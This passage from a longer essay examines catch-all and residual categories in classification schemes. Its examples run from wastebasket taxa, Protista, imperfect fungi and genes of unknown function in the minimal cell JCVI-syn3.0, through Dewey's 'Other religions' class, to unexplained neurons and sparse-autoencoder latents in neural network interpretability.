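Even if every named class is a clade, the remainder usually isn't. Suppose a family tree first forks into A and B, and B later forks into B1 and B2. If a biologist names only B1, the remainder is A and B2. Their latest common ancestor is also an ancestor of B1, so the remainder leaves out some of that ancestor's descendants and isn't a clade. When a biologist names a single clade, the remainder is also a clade only if the named one is a branch of the first fork, as when naming A leaves B.

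Taxonomists have dealt with wastebasket taxa in several ways. They kept *Megalosaurus* but tightened its definition, which excluded most of the bones once assigned to it. They abandoned the flowering-plant family Flacourtiaceae and moved its genera to other families, including the willow family. In 2022 they split the wasp family Pteromalidae into 24 families.

### Protista

The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel proposed the kingdom Protista in 1866 for organisms that were neither clearly plants nor clearly animals. He included bacteria and, at first, sponges, but later biologists removed both. By 1969, when Robert Whittaker published the five-kingdom scheme that many textbooks adopted, Protista held roughly any organism that had a cell nucleus but was not an animal, plant or fungus.

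Lynn Margulis and other biologists also added the seaweeds to the kingdom, which they called Protoctista. Like PDD-NOS, the class changed in scope. A group that students had learned to think of as single-celled now included giant kelp tens of meters long.

From the late 1970s, biologists could compare organisms by their ribosomal RNA, a molecule that is found in every cell and evolves slowly. The comparisons showed that choanoflagellates, single cells that swim with a whip-like tail, are the closest living relatives of animals. They are therefore more closely related to humans than to most other organisms in their old kingdom. The comparisons also showed that green algae are close to land plants, and that water molds, which biologists had often classed with the fungi, are closer to kelp.

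In 2005 an international group of specialists published a classification without a kingdom Protista. It sorted all organisms with nuclei into six large groups, several of which researchers have since redrawn. People still use "protist" as an informal term, like "invertebrate".

The catch-all class Protista shrank because researchers found out what was in it, and some of their findings mattered for medicine. *Pneumocystis*, which causes pneumonia in people with weakened immune systems, was long considered a protist, but in 1988 researchers used its RNA to show that it is a fungus. The malaria parasite turned out to contain the remnant of a chloroplast, inherited from a photosynthetic ancestor, and some antibiotics kill the parasite by acting on this remnant. Nobody could have predicted such a target from the parasite's membership in Protista, because other protists didn't reliably have it.

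### Fungi with no known sexual stage

Mycologists traditionally sorted the larger fungi by the spores that form after mating. In ascomycetes, which include morels and baker's yeast, these spores develop inside a sac. In basidiomycetes, which include most mushrooms, they develop on the outside of a club-shaped cell. But many molds, even after years in a laboratory, produce only asexual spores, each of which grows into a copy of its parent, so mycologists could not classify them this way.

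Mycologists put fungi with no known sexual stage in a division of their own, the Deuteromycota, or "imperfect fungi". It included *Penicillium*, the source of penicillin, and many molds that attack crops. Mycologists grouped these fungi by appearance. Hyphomycetes bear their spores on exposed threads, while coelomycetes form them inside a small cavity. These groups helped people identify a mold under the microscope but did not show how the fungi were related.

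In the terms used for medical records, most of these fungi were NOS cases. They belonged to an existing class, usually the ascomycetes, but biologists couldn't place them without a sexual stage, which the fungus had lost or nobody had seen. *Aspergillus fumigatus*, a common cause of lung infections, had no known sexual stage until 2009, when researchers found one by crossing compatible strains and waiting six months.

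The arrangement also gave many fungi two names. Mycologists called the asexual stage of one wheat fungus *Fusarium graminearum* and its sexual stage *Gibberella zeae*. The rules of botanical naming, which also cover fungi, allowed both names even after researchers showed that both stages were the same organism. A literature search under one name could miss work published under the other.

DNA sequencing removed the need for the division, because a mycologist can compare the genes of a mold whether or not it ever mates. In 2011 the International Botanical Congress in Melbourne ended the system of separate names, under the slogan "one fungus, one name". Mycologists now classify *Penicillium* as an ascomycete, in the same family as *Aspergillus*.

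Many genera of asexually reproducing fungi still have no exact place in the classification. *Towards incorporating asexually reproducing fungi in the natural classification* (Wijayawardene, Hyde and colleagues, 2021) counts 3,653 genera that reproduce asexually. Mycologists know more than one form of the fungus in 687 of them. Another 1,544 have no known link to a sexual form and no DNA data, so the paper lists them only as ascomycetes of uncertain position. That leaves about 1,400 genera that have a more exact place, although nobody has linked them to a sexual stage.

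The 1,544 genera make up 42 percent of the total, but they contain only about 3,850 of some 30,000 species, or 13 percent. They average two or three species each, while the other genera average about twelve. Either percentage alone gives a poor idea of how much remains unclassified.

Wijayawardene and colleagues want mycologists to collect these fungi again and sequence them, because some may belong to unrecognized lineages. Mycologists had already created a new phylum, the level just below a kingdom, for the asexual genus *Calcarisporiella* in 2018, after studying it. Most of the imperfect fungi were NOS cases that fitted into existing groups once someone had the data, but at least one was an NEC case, and nobody could tell which kind a fungus was until someone sequenced it.

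### Incertae sedis

Taxonomists call such genera *incertae sedis*, Latin for "of uncertain placement". They attach the phrase to the name of the smallest group to which an organism certainly belongs. "Helotiales genera incertae sedis" are genera that belong to the order Helotiales but to no known family. Listing two genera this way implies no closer kinship between them than with the rest of the order, whereas placing two molds in the Deuteromycota could suggest that they were related.

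This is similar to how ontology builders file an item under its parent class. Taxonomists also note that the placement is unfinished, and readers can see from the level how far the item has been classified.

The 2021 counts in *Outline of Fungi and fungus-like taxa* (Wijayawardene, Hyde and colleagues, 2022) include 1,466 genera classified only as ascomycetes. Another 274 belong to the class Dothideomycetes but to no known order or family, and 144 belong to the order Helotiales but to no known family. Adding up every level gives about 3,185 unplaced fungal genera, roughly 2,700 of them ascomycetes.

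The drop from 1,544 genera in the study of asexual fungi to 1,466 in the outline doesn't measure a year's progress, because the earlier study counted only asexual genera without DNA data, while the outline covers the whole phylum and its editors made their own decisions about which genera to accept.

An organism can have a known family but an unknown order. *Hyperparasitic Fungi on Black Mildews (Meliolales, Ascomycota)* covers 189 species that live on other parasitic fungi, and 110 of them have an uncertain position at one or more levels. The class is unknown for 61 species, the order for 106 and the family for 67. At least 39 species must therefore have a known family but no known order, because mycologists recognize the family but can't tell which order it belongs to. A single count of "unclassified" species would not show which levels are unknown.

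One weakness of the label is that it records the level at which placement is uncertain but not the reason. A genus may be incertae sedis because the only specimen is a century old and yields no usable DNA, because different genes point to different relatives, or because it belongs to a lineage without a name. Such cases can also end differently. Ornithologists once listed both the New World vultures and a small African songbird, Bocage's longbill, as incertae sedis. The vultures eventually got their own order, while a 2015 DNA study placed the longbill in the existing family of wagtails and pipits.

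Taxonomists can also be too quick to clear the list of unplaced organisms. In 1995 a mycologist described a new genus, *Vaginatispora*, from a freshwater fungus in Australia, and a year later others proposed merging it into the older genus *Massarina* because the two looked alike. According to Wijayawardene and colleagues, DNA has since confirmed *Vaginatispora* as a distinct genus with eight species. The merger would have hidden the mistake, because it would have left no fungus unplaced. Wijayawardene and colleagues advise mycologists to hold off on such mergers until they have enough genetic data. They also estimate that the roughly 150,000 named fungal species are only 5 to 10 percent of those that exist, and the rest don't appear in any list of unplaced fungi.

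### Genes whose function nobody knows

A newly sequenced genome is a long string of letters. Software looks for stretches that could encode a protein, translates them and compares each result with databases of studied proteins. If it finds a close match, it copies the name of the known protein. Otherwise, it usually labels the result a "hypothetical protein", which means that the cell may not make the protein at all and that, if it does, nobody knows what the protein is for.

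When the same unexplained gene turns up in many species, annotators call its product a "conserved hypothetical protein". This largely removes the doubt about whether the gene is functional, because a useless gene would probably have decayed in at least some of those species. *Persistence of Functional Protein Domains in Mycoplasma Species* repeats the general finding that such proteins are more likely than others to be essential.

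Researchers also classify parts of proteins. A *domain* is a section that folds into its own shape and recurs in different proteins. Pfam, a widely used database of protein families, gives a domain whose function nobody knows a number and the label "domain of unknown function", or DUF. Roughly a fifth of Pfam's families have been DUFs. A DUF differs from a wastebasket taxon because its members resemble each other closely enough to show common descent, so if an experiment reveals what one member does, researchers have a good first guess about all the others.

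The COG database (Clusters of Orthologous Genes) groups genes from different microbes when they descend from the same ancestral gene, and it assigns each group a letter for its function. Two letters mark incomplete knowledge: R for "general function prediction only" and S for "function unknown". Biochemists may know that a protein in R is an enzyme that cuts other molecules, but not which molecules it cuts or why the cell needs them cut. Many classification schemes would put R and S proteins in a single class, although a biochemist would know how to begin testing the enzyme and might not know how to begin testing a protein in S.

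The Gene Ontology (GO) is a shared vocabulary for what genes do, which curators use to annotate genes based on the scientific literature. It once had classes such as "molecular function unknown", but its editors dropped them in 2006. A curator who looks for evidence and finds none now attaches the gene to the most general term, "molecular function", and adds the evidence code ND, for "no biological data available". The code shows that somebody has looked, which the general term alone would not. The annotation is also dated, so later curators can see how old the search is.

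| Label | What researchers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical protein | The DNA looks like a gene for a protein | What the protein does, and sometimes whether it exists |
| Conserved hypothetical protein | Many species have the gene | What the protein does |
| Domain of unknown function | Several proteins share this section by descent | What the section does |
| COG class R | The general type of activity | The exact task and its purpose |
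| COG class S | The genes in the group are related | Any function |
| GO root term with code ND | A curator searched on a certain date and found no data | The function |
| No GO annotation | Nothing on record | The function, and whether anyone has looked |

None of these labels shows whether the organism needs the gene. To find out, researchers have to remove the gene or disable it.

### A cell with only the genes it needs

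Mycoplasmas are bacteria with small genomes and no cell walls. Most are parasites that take many nutrients from their hosts. *Mycoplasma genitalium* has genes for 476 proteins, fewer than any other known natural bacterium that can grow outside other cells. Experiments first suggested that 265 to 351 of its genes were essential, and later ones raised the estimate to about 370.

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute wanted to build a cell that had only the genes it needed. They chose *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of goats, because its whole genome is easier to manipulate. In 2010 they synthesized nearly all of its natural genome from chemicals and transplanted the result into a cell of a related species, which it then controlled. The resulting organism, named JCVI-syn1.0, had 901 genes.

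The researchers then designed a much smaller genome, based largely on what biologists already knew about gene functions. According to the review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, they synthesized this genome in eight segments, but it did not produce a living cell.

They needed better evidence about which genes mattered, so they used *transposons*, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome at roughly random points and usually disable any gene they land in. The researchers let a large population of cells with insertions grow, then mapped the insertions in the survivors. If many survivors have an insertion in a particular gene, the cell can do without it, and if none do, the gene is probably essential. This method works even when a gene's function is unknown.

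According to the review, the researchers sorted the 901 genes into five groups. They found no insertions in 240 genes, which they classed as essential. Another 48 were quasi-essential, meaning a cell without one of them might survive but grow very badly. Losing any of 126 others could impair growth, and losing any of a further 55 might slow it slightly. The remaining 432 were nonessential. The failed design had left out quasi-essential genes, and although a cell can survive losing one of these, the harm accumulates as more are lost.

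The transposon experiment disables one gene at a time, so it can't detect when two genes do the same essential job. A cell that loses either gene grows normally, which makes both look dispensable, but a cell that loses both dies. The researchers therefore had to build each reduced genome and see whether it worked. Hutchison (2016) reports that they reached the final version after four cycles of design, construction and testing. An intermediate cell, JCVI-syn2.0, had 516 genes.

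JCVI-syn3.0 has 473 genes, of which 438 encode proteins and 35 encode RNA molecules that the cell uses directly. No other known bacterium can grow in a rich medium with so few genes. JCVI-syn3.0 divides about every three hours, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* notes that the designers kept a few genes that seemed nonessential to make the genome easier to design and build.

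The researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes (31.5 percent). For 84 of these, they had a general idea, such as the type of reaction an enzyme carries out. They did not know what the other 65 did. Some of the 149 have counterparts in many other species, including humans, so the gap in knowledge extended well beyond one goat parasite.

### How many are still unexplained

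Other researchers began proposing functions within months. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, took an engineering approach. They worked out what any cell would have to do, including tasks that biologists tend to overlook, and then looked for unexplained genes that might do it. For example, a cell makes chemical mistakes, so it must neutralize toxic by-products and dispose of damaged proteins. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism* reports that computer analysis has suggested functions for 66 of the 149 genes. Of these, 24 may encode transporters, which move substances across the cell membrane.

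The latest count comes from Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They started with the proteins whose original labels contained no information about function, then removed those that Danchin and Fang had explained, which left 56. They predicted functions for about a quarter of these, leaving roughly 42 proteins without a predicted function, or one in ten of those the cell encodes.

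| Standard | Number without a known function |
|---|---|
| No specific function, 2016 | 149 genes |
| Not even a broad functional category, 2016 | 79 genes |
| No clue at all, 2016 | 65 genes |
| Still no informative label after Danchin and Fang's proposals | 56 proteins |
| Still no prediction in 2026 | About 42 proteins |

The fall from 149 to 42 exaggerates the progress because the two figures are based on different standards. The strictest comparison counts only genes or proteins whose function is completely unknown, and that number fell from 65 genes in 2016 to about 42 proteins. Many of the 84 genes with a general prediction may still lack an exact one. The new functions are also mostly predictions from computer comparisons, and laboratory tests may overturn some.

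Mushegian and colleagues used two kinds of comparison. One matches the sequence of a protein against statistical profiles of known families, which can detect relatives too distant for an ordinary search. The other compares shapes, using three-dimensional structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. For one essential protein, the best sequence match was too weak to mean much, but the predicted shape closely matched more than twenty known structures. Most relatives of those structures bind to fatty molecules in membranes, so this protein may do so too. (Sparse autoencoders trained on protein models are a newer source of such suggestions.)

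Another essential protein resembles transporters that carry sugars or the building blocks of DNA. The cell has genes for digesting a certain group of sugars, but nobody had found the transporter that brings them in. The cell also takes up building blocks of DNA by an unknown route. The protein could be the missing transporter in either case, and only an experiment can show which.

A third case shows the danger of copying a label from the nearest match. One essential protein resembles MurJ, which in *E. coli* helps build the cell wall by moving a wall component across the membrane. Automatic annotation could easily have taken the protein out of the unknown class and given it the same function, but mycoplasmas have no cell wall. The protein may instead move other fatty molecules across the membrane, but the cell seems to have a separate pair of proteins for that, and nobody knows why it would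 need both.

The 56 unexplained proteins also differ from the rest. Of these, 60.7 percent have no recognizable domain, compared with 10.7 percent of all the proteins in the cell. This difference is partly circular, since a protein without a familiar domain is hard to explain. But the unexplained proteins are also shorter on average and contain only half as much beta strand, one of the two main structural elements of proteins. It would be risky to treat them as a random sample of the cell's proteins.

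### Unexplained and indispensable

In 2016, almost a third of the genes in JCVI-syn3.0, a cell stripped down to its necessities, had no specific known function. This is strong evidence against the idea that most unexplained genes do little for a cell in a laboratory. A biologist might reasonably have guessed that before, because decades of research on the basic machinery of life had presumably missed only minor genes.

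The measurements by Mushegian and colleagues allow a rough check on whether genes for proteins with no recognizable domain were easier to remove. The natural bacterium has 829 proteins, of which 13.6 percent, or about 113, have no recognizable domain. The minimal cell has 438, of which 10.7 percent, or about 47, have none. So about 42 percent of the proteins without a recognizable domain were kept, compared with 53 percent of all proteins. Proteins without a recognizable domain were somewhat more likely to be dispensable, but removing all of them would have killed the cell.

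These figures apply to one bacterium in a rich laboratory medium, which supplies nutrients that many other cells have to make themselves. A different medium would change the list of necessary genes, and some of the genes the researchers removed may well be essential inside a goat. Several of the newly explained proteins resemble parts of bacterial immune systems, which protect against viruses. It is unclear why a cell would need them in a laboratory flask with no viruses.

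## What have libraries done with subjects their schemes did not foresee?

Revising a library classification takes physical work, which mycologists did not face when they abolished the division for fungi with no known sexual stage. As the University of Illinois Library explains in *Dewey → Library of Congress Classification*, the class number forms the basis of the call number, the code on the spine that shows where a book belongs. If the number changes, someone has to fetch the book, correct its catalog record, relabel it and shelve it somewhere else. Subjects can therefore stay in an unsuitable class for decades after librarians agree that they should move.

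### Why the numbers rarely change

Most American public and school libraries use the Dewey Decimal Classification, which the librarian Melvil Dewey published in 1876. It has ten main classes, numbered 000 to 900. Each class has ten divisions, each division has ten sections, and digits after a decimal point mark finer subjects.

Many earlier libraries numbered a book by its room, tier and shelf, so they had to renumber books whenever they moved them. Dewey's numbers stood for subjects, so a book could keep its number in a new building as long as the number kept its meaning. In the second edition, of 1885, Dewey promised that later editions would add numbers for new subjects without changing the old ones, a policy that librarians call the "integrity of numbers". The survey article *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* quotes an 1896 letter in which he compares a classification to pigeonholes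 for papers and says people would think a man slightly unbalanced if he tore up his desk every few years to regroup them.

This stability made the scheme less accurate. The survey article cites James Blake, who found in 2011 that Dewey still arranged mammals essentially as it had in 1885. In 1996 the editors moved the egg-laying mammals between the marsupials and the placental mammals. This saved numbers but contradicted the family tree, in which marsupials and placentals are each other's closest relatives.

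Having only ten numbers at each level also encourages catch-all classes. In Dewey's table of places, eight numbers for Europe cover regions such as Scandinavia and the Italian peninsula, and the ninth is "Other parts of Europe", which includes Greece and Switzerland.

Dewey's editors decide which subjects get their own number by *literary warrant*, the rule that a class needs a body of published work to justify it, which the librarian E. Wyndham Hulme introduced in 1911. In 1965 Dewey's editor, Benjamin Custer, gave a rough threshold. If American libraries held more than ten to twenty titles on a specific topic within one number, the editors would presume that it should have its own subdivision. A topic with five books stays in a broader number, however important it is, much as "Prime Minister" stays in a residual class of occupations.

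Custer's threshold also depends on what American libraries have bought. Lorraine Nero reported in 2006 that the music of Trinidad and Tobago was hard to classify in Dewey, in part because the local literature had not counted toward the warrant. The editors also apply the rule inconsistently. The survey article found no entry for "knowledge organization", a field with many books in English, yet swifts have a number (598.762) that retrieved no books from either the Library of Congress catalog or WorldCat, a catalog shared by libraries worldwide.

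### "Other religions"

In 1876 Dewey gave Christianity seven of the ten divisions in class 200, the religion class, from 220 for the Bible to 280 for "Christian Sects". All other faiths shared 290, "Non-christian Religions". In the current edition, 290 is labeled "Other religions" and Christianity still has seven divisions, according to a comparison of the two editions by OCLC (2024), the library cooperative that owns the scheme.

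Much of 290 is a catch-all class in name only, because many of its numbers identify a specific religion or group of religions. In Moody Bible Institute's *200-299 (Religion) Dewey Decimal Guide*, 292 is for Greek and Roman religion, 293 for Germanic religion, 294 for religions of Indian origin, 295 for Zoroastrianism and 296 for Judaism. Islam shares 297 with Babism and the Bahá'í Faith. The remaining religions, including Taoism, Shinto, Native American religions and Scientology, go in 299. Within 299 is a smaller catch-all class, OCLC's 299.59, for religions of "miscellaneous southeast Asian origin". The Christian divisions also have a catch-all class, 289.9, "Denominations and sects not provided for elsewhere", where the schedule published by OCLC (2012) puts the Plymouth Brethren and the Christadelphians.

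The contents of 290 have changed over time. Mormonism was at 298, among the non-Christian religions, until the tenth edition of 1919 moved it to 289, among the Christian denominations. Under the current schedule, classifiers place an unlisted sect with the religion its members say it belongs to. Comparative religion used to be at 291. In 1996 the editors moved some general Christian topics out of 201–209, and they later used those numbers for general works on religion, so 290 now covers only specific religions. A library that made all these moves would have fewer books in 290 even if its collection had not changed.

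LibraryThing's *MDS 200.006*, a page from a website where readers catalog their books, gives an idea of how full the divisions are. Of 681,242 works on religion, 548,289 (80 percent) are in the seven Christian divisions and 88,778 (13 percent) are in 290. Since 290 is one of ten divisions, its share of the works is not far out of proportion. By the standard of literary warrant, the arrangement suits this collection fairly well, though it would suit a library in Cairo or Bangkok much less well.

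The crowding in 290 makes its numbers longer. It holds more than twice as many works as the division for the history of Christianity, which has 37,183. Methodist churches have the number 287, while Shinto has 299.561. Long numbers are harder to fit on a spine and to remember on the way to the shelf, and finer topics within Shinto need even longer ones.

Dewey's editors first responded by offering alternatives. By 1996 a library could choose among five options for giving one religion more room. Under the first, a library in a mainly Muslim country could use 220–280 for Islam and move the Bible and Christianity to 298, among the "other" religions.

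Oh and Yeo (2001), in *Suggesting an Option for DDC Class Religion (200)*, point out that these options help only where one religion predominates. Among Koreans with a religion in 1994, 48.9 percent were Buddhists and 48.2 percent were Christians. Korean libraries had made their own changes. Yonsei University moved Buddhism from the standard 294 to 291, and Dongkook University moved it to 210.

The Korean Decimal Classification, a separate national scheme, gives one division each to Buddhism, Christianity, Taoism, Chondoism (a religion founded in Korea), Shinto, Hinduism and Islam. It also has a division for "Other religions", numbered 290.

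### Two ways to rewrite a religion class

The Universal Decimal Classification (UDC) began as a Belgian expansion of Dewey's scheme and is common in large research libraries. Its editors replaced its religion class in 2000. Broughton's *A new classification for the literature of religion* describes three forms of bias the editors wanted to remove: ordering or numbering that makes one faith look dominant, vocabulary that belongs to one faith, and finer subdivisions for one faith than for others. A 1993 draft had reduced a strong Roman Catholic bias but still favored Christianity.

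The new class has two parts, a list of faiths and a single table of topics that applies to all of them. A cataloger appends the topic's number to the faith's number. In Broughton's provisional numbers, Hinduism is 23 and monastic orders are -77, so a book on Hindu monastic orders gets 23-77. The same -77 works for Buddhism or Christianity. Every faith therefore has equally fine subdivisions, even if nobody has yet published enough to justify them. Vocabulary was harder to fix, because European words for religious ideas are mostly Christian. The editors gave the same number to roughly equivalent ideas, such as the Christian saint and the Buddhist bodhisattva.

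There aren't enough two-digit numbers for every faith, so Hinduism, Buddhism, Judaism, Christianity and Islam have two digits each, while other faiths may have more. Broughton says that a longer number doesn't mean lower status.

Dewey's editors borrowed from this work but kept their own religion class. According to OCLC's *200 Religion Class*, they worked with Ia McIlwaine, a former UDC editor, on an optional arrangement that orders religions by region and period to reduce Christian bias. The 2024 presentation compares the numbers, and the schedule, *Optional arrangement for the Bible and specific religions*, gives the number for Sikhism.

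| Subject | Standard number | Optional number |
|---|---|---|
| Religions of Chinese origin | 299.51 | 221 |
| Sikhism | 294.6 | 229 |
| Native religions of North America | 299.7 | 239.7 |
| Judaism | 296 | 251 |
| Christianity, apart from the Bible | 230–280 | 252–279 |
| Islam | 297 | 281–298 |

The Bible moves to 240. Christianity, including the Bible, takes up about 38 of the hundred three-digit numbers, compared with 70 in the standard order. Islam, which used to share one number, has 18. No division is labelled "other" any more, and the new 290 contains modern spiritual movements, Wicca and part of Islam.

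The standard order remains the default. OCLC's presenters attributed this partly to inertia, the lack of a good alternative and "the scourge of literary warrant". Some public libraries have switched anyway. In Lawrence, Kansas, five staff members converted 2,500 books, audiobooks and DVDs in one week, after a couple of months of planning and weeding. In Springfield, Massachusetts, about half of the new numbers were shorter than the old ones and 28 percent were the same length, so roughly a fifth were longer.

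These were small jobs, since religion items made up little more than 1 percent of the stock in either city. Lawrence's staff relabeled 500 items per person per week. At that rate, one employee would need nearly four years to relabel 100,000 volumes on religion in a research library.

### Computing

Computing did not exist as a subject in 1876, but by the 1970s libraries had many books on it. Catalogers put most of them under 001.6, "data processing", a subdivision of the number for knowledge in general. Numbers for programming languages ran to seven digits, as in 001.6424. Books on building computers went under 621.38, with electronic engineering.

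In 1985 the Dewey Decimal Classification's editors published a separate schedule that gave computing the numbers 004, 005 and 006. Broadly, 004 is for computers and data processing in general, 005 is for programming, and 006 is for special methods such as artificial intelligence. The main class containing these numbers was originally for encyclopedias and other general works. It is now called "Computer science, information and general works".

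The editors did not have to reuse any numbers for this, so a library could put new books in 005 and leave the old ones at 001.64. Readers would then have to look in two places, but neither number would mislead them. Religion was harder to fix this way. Class 200 also has free numbers, including 244, 245 and 288, but they are scattered through the Christian divisions and would not suit, for example, the religions of East Asia.

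### Phoenix schedules

If a field has no convenient block of free numbers, the editors can discard its whole schedule and build a new one from the same numbers. Librarians call the result a *phoenix schedule*. The first ones, for inorganic and organic chemistry (546 and 547), appeared in the sixteenth edition in 1958. These numbers changed meaning immediately, whereas the official practice had been to leave a canceled number empty for 25 years before reusing it, by which time a library might have discarded many of the old books. Psychology followed in 1965, law and mathematics in 1971, and music in 1989. Custer spread the revisions over several editions so that libraries would not have to relabel everything at once. Gerard (2000), in *A "Phoenix Schedule" for the Dewey '200s'*, proposed one for religion with Bahá'í libraries in mind, but the editors have kept the standard order.

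Librarians had reasons besides cost to distrust large revisions. The fifteenth edition of the Dewey Decimal Classification, published in 1951, cut the scheme from 31,434 entries to 4,621. Books from the deleted subdivisions went back to broader numbers, and many libraries switched to the Library of Congress Classification. The next edition raised the total to nearly 18,000.

Earlier editors had also sometimes broken Dewey's promise. *Book Classification and the Problem of Change*, which Haykin wrote in 1955 while he edited the scheme, gives several examples. The number 333.9 meant fisheries through the ninth edition and water rights after it. General European history since the fall of Rome had filled 940.1 to 940.9, but the tenth edition compressed the earlier periods into 940.1 and 940.2 to make room for the First World War and what came after. A library that adopted the new numbers without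 relabeling its old books would have had earlier European history and the 1920s together at 940.5. This is worse than having one subject in two places, because a reader who finds a shelf of relevant books has no reason to suspect that the others are elsewhere.

Haykin complained that librarians rejected official changes because of the expense and then made changes of their own. He doubted that any sizable library followed the published scheme in every important respect. One of the country's largest public libraries picked numbers from both the fourteenth and fifteenth editions. Local changes can also remain in use after people forget the reasons for them. Columbia University moved nearly all its books on Christian churches out of the 280s but left the Church Fathers at 281.1, and according to its guide there is "no documentation" of the reason.

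A catalog record can reduce the confusion by naming the edition a number comes from, a precaution that would also suit labels for neural features. OCLC's sample record for the optional arrangement gives the number, the edition (23) and a code marking the number as optional. But the editors now update the twenty-third edition continuously and plan no twenty-fourth, so "23" covers every change since 2011.

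### Viewpoint, stability and cost

Critics of schemes like Dewey's argue that an "other" class reflects the viewpoint of the scheme's makers. Building on Bowker and Star, Bullard and Turner (2024) write in *Knowledge Organization and Nation Building* that declaring a category real means hiding whatever does not fit it neatly. They are not discussing 290, but its history supports their point. The original label defined most of the world's religions by what they were not, and the Korean scheme shows that librarians in another country would class different religions as "other". School Library Journal's *Move Over, Melvil! Momentum Grows to Eliminate Bias and Racism* reports that a growing number of school and youth librarians want to dismantle Dewey because they consider it outdated and biased.

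That might not solve the problem, since a library needs somewhere to put subjects with few books, and its staff have to decide which subjects those are. The UDC comes closest to solving it, because it gives a small faith the same subdivisions as a large one.

Defenders value having a shared system. In School Library Journal's *Librarians Weigh in on Arizona's Dewey-Less Library*, the school librarian Francis Fourie praises a scheme that lets people walk into any library in the world and find a book at the same address. In 1996 more than 200,000 libraries in 135 countries used Dewey. The survey article argues instead that few readers use many libraries, and that the main benefit is cheaper cataloging. Libraries also never quite achieved the consistency Fourie praises, given the local changes that Haykin described and the three places where a Korean reader might have found Buddhism.

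The argument from cost has partly reversed since Haykin's time. Libraries now copy most class numbers from shared catalog records, so new books arrive with current numbers. A library that keeps an old number has to correct each incoming record, which favors accepting official revisions. Copying also discourages the optional arrangement, because libraries that choose it have to convert the standard numbers on new records. Lawrence's staff made a conversion table to speed this up.

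## How large are the catch-all classes in taxonomies of neural features?

Researchers who sort neurons and latents have no shared scheme like Dewey's or the ICD. Each project chooses its own units, defines its own classes and decides how closely a unit must match a class to belong to it. The catch-all classes hold from about 4 percent to almost 90 percent of the units, and few hold between a quarter and a half. Many projects don't state the figure, so readers have to subtract the named classes from the total.

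### Neurons in image networks

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, into families. These included detectors for edges at a particular angle, contrasts between two colors, curves, and the boundaries of objects. They classified each neuron using the photographs that made it fire, synthetic images designed to excite it, and its connections to neighboring layers. They called the families ad hoc and suspected that only some were "real". They studied a few neurons in great detail but spent only a few minutes on many others.

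In the first layer, detectors for edges and color contrasts make up 85 percent of the neurons, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the project. That leaves 15 percent for all other types. In slides for a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) put coverage of early vision, the first five layers, at about 80 percent. Across the whole network, the team understood only about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", or about 30 percent. If both figures use the same standard, about 850 of the 3,000 were in the first five layers, and the team understood about a quarter of the neurons in the later layers.

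The other 7,000 neurons were unclassified for several reasons. The team had analyzed "thousands" of neurons, so it had probably not examined many of the rest closely. Some were polysemantic. In the fifth layer, the team found neurons that seemed halfway to detecting an animal's body part but still fired for many other things, so neither a simple name like "curve" nor a specific one like "head" suited them.

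An older method, Network Dissection, uses a fixed list of visual concepts instead of human judgment. A program takes the image areas where a neuron fires and the areas that people have marked as showing a concept, and divides their overlap by their combined area. MIT CSAIL, which developed the method, lists the results for 96 neurons in the first layer of one network. Only 13 reach the required overlap of 4 percent with any concept, so the other 83, or 86 percent, go unlabeled. The concepts that do match are mostly colors and textures, such as "red" and "veined". Many first-layer neurons in image networks detect edges, and the list has no concept like "edge at 45 degrees", so most of the unlabeled neurons are probably NEC cases.

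*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that Olah's team had sorted, with two to eight times as many latents as each layer had neurons. This replaces 1,056 neurons with about 7,000 latents, so even if every neuron had been sorted, most of the classification would remain to be done.

Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, annotated 6,600 latents by hand, 200 from each layer of three vision transformers, and grouped similar ones into categories such as colors, lines and objects. In a separate blind test, people rated samples of latents and neurons as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). The latents scored higher than the neurons in every layer.

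An average score of this kind doesn't show how large the catch-all class is. An average of 0.75 could mean that a quarter of the latents were uninterpretable and the rest were clear, or that half were clear and half were "maybe". Kim and colleagues found the lowest scores in the middle layers, where some latents represented things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. People could interpret these only with a lot of effort, so a hurried annotator would put more latents in the catch-all class.

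### Latents that fire all the time

Most latents rarely fire, but some, called *dense* latents, fire on more than 10 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, into six classes, each with an automated test.

| Class | What the latents track | Cutoff for membership |
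|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in a particular text | Over 75 percent of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions that the model's final step almost ignores | Over 0.2 of the latent's input weight lies in these directions |
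| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with a score above 0.75 (guessing scores 0.5) |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The context-binding class covers latents that fire on long stretches of text and seem to represent different things in different texts. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino while another fired on the search for a buyer. In a second text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference, respectively. Sun and colleagues used their most elaborate test for this class. They had the model continue a text while they pushed its activations toward one latent or the other, a technique called *steering*. A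 second language model then judged which latent's passages the continuation resembled.

For the best pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent unclear when the passages came from other texts. A labeling program that gathers examples from many texts would find no common theme in such a latent and would probably put it in the catch-all class.

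Sun and colleagues "explained less than half of dense SAE features", so the catch-all class holds more than half. They chose what they call reasonable cutoffs for the tests that assign latents to classes, and they don't expect the tests to be perfect. A few latents pass two tests, and a fixed order of priority decides their class. Looser cutoffs would shrink the catch-all class even if no one learned more about the latents, as with the DSM-5 criteria for eating disorders.

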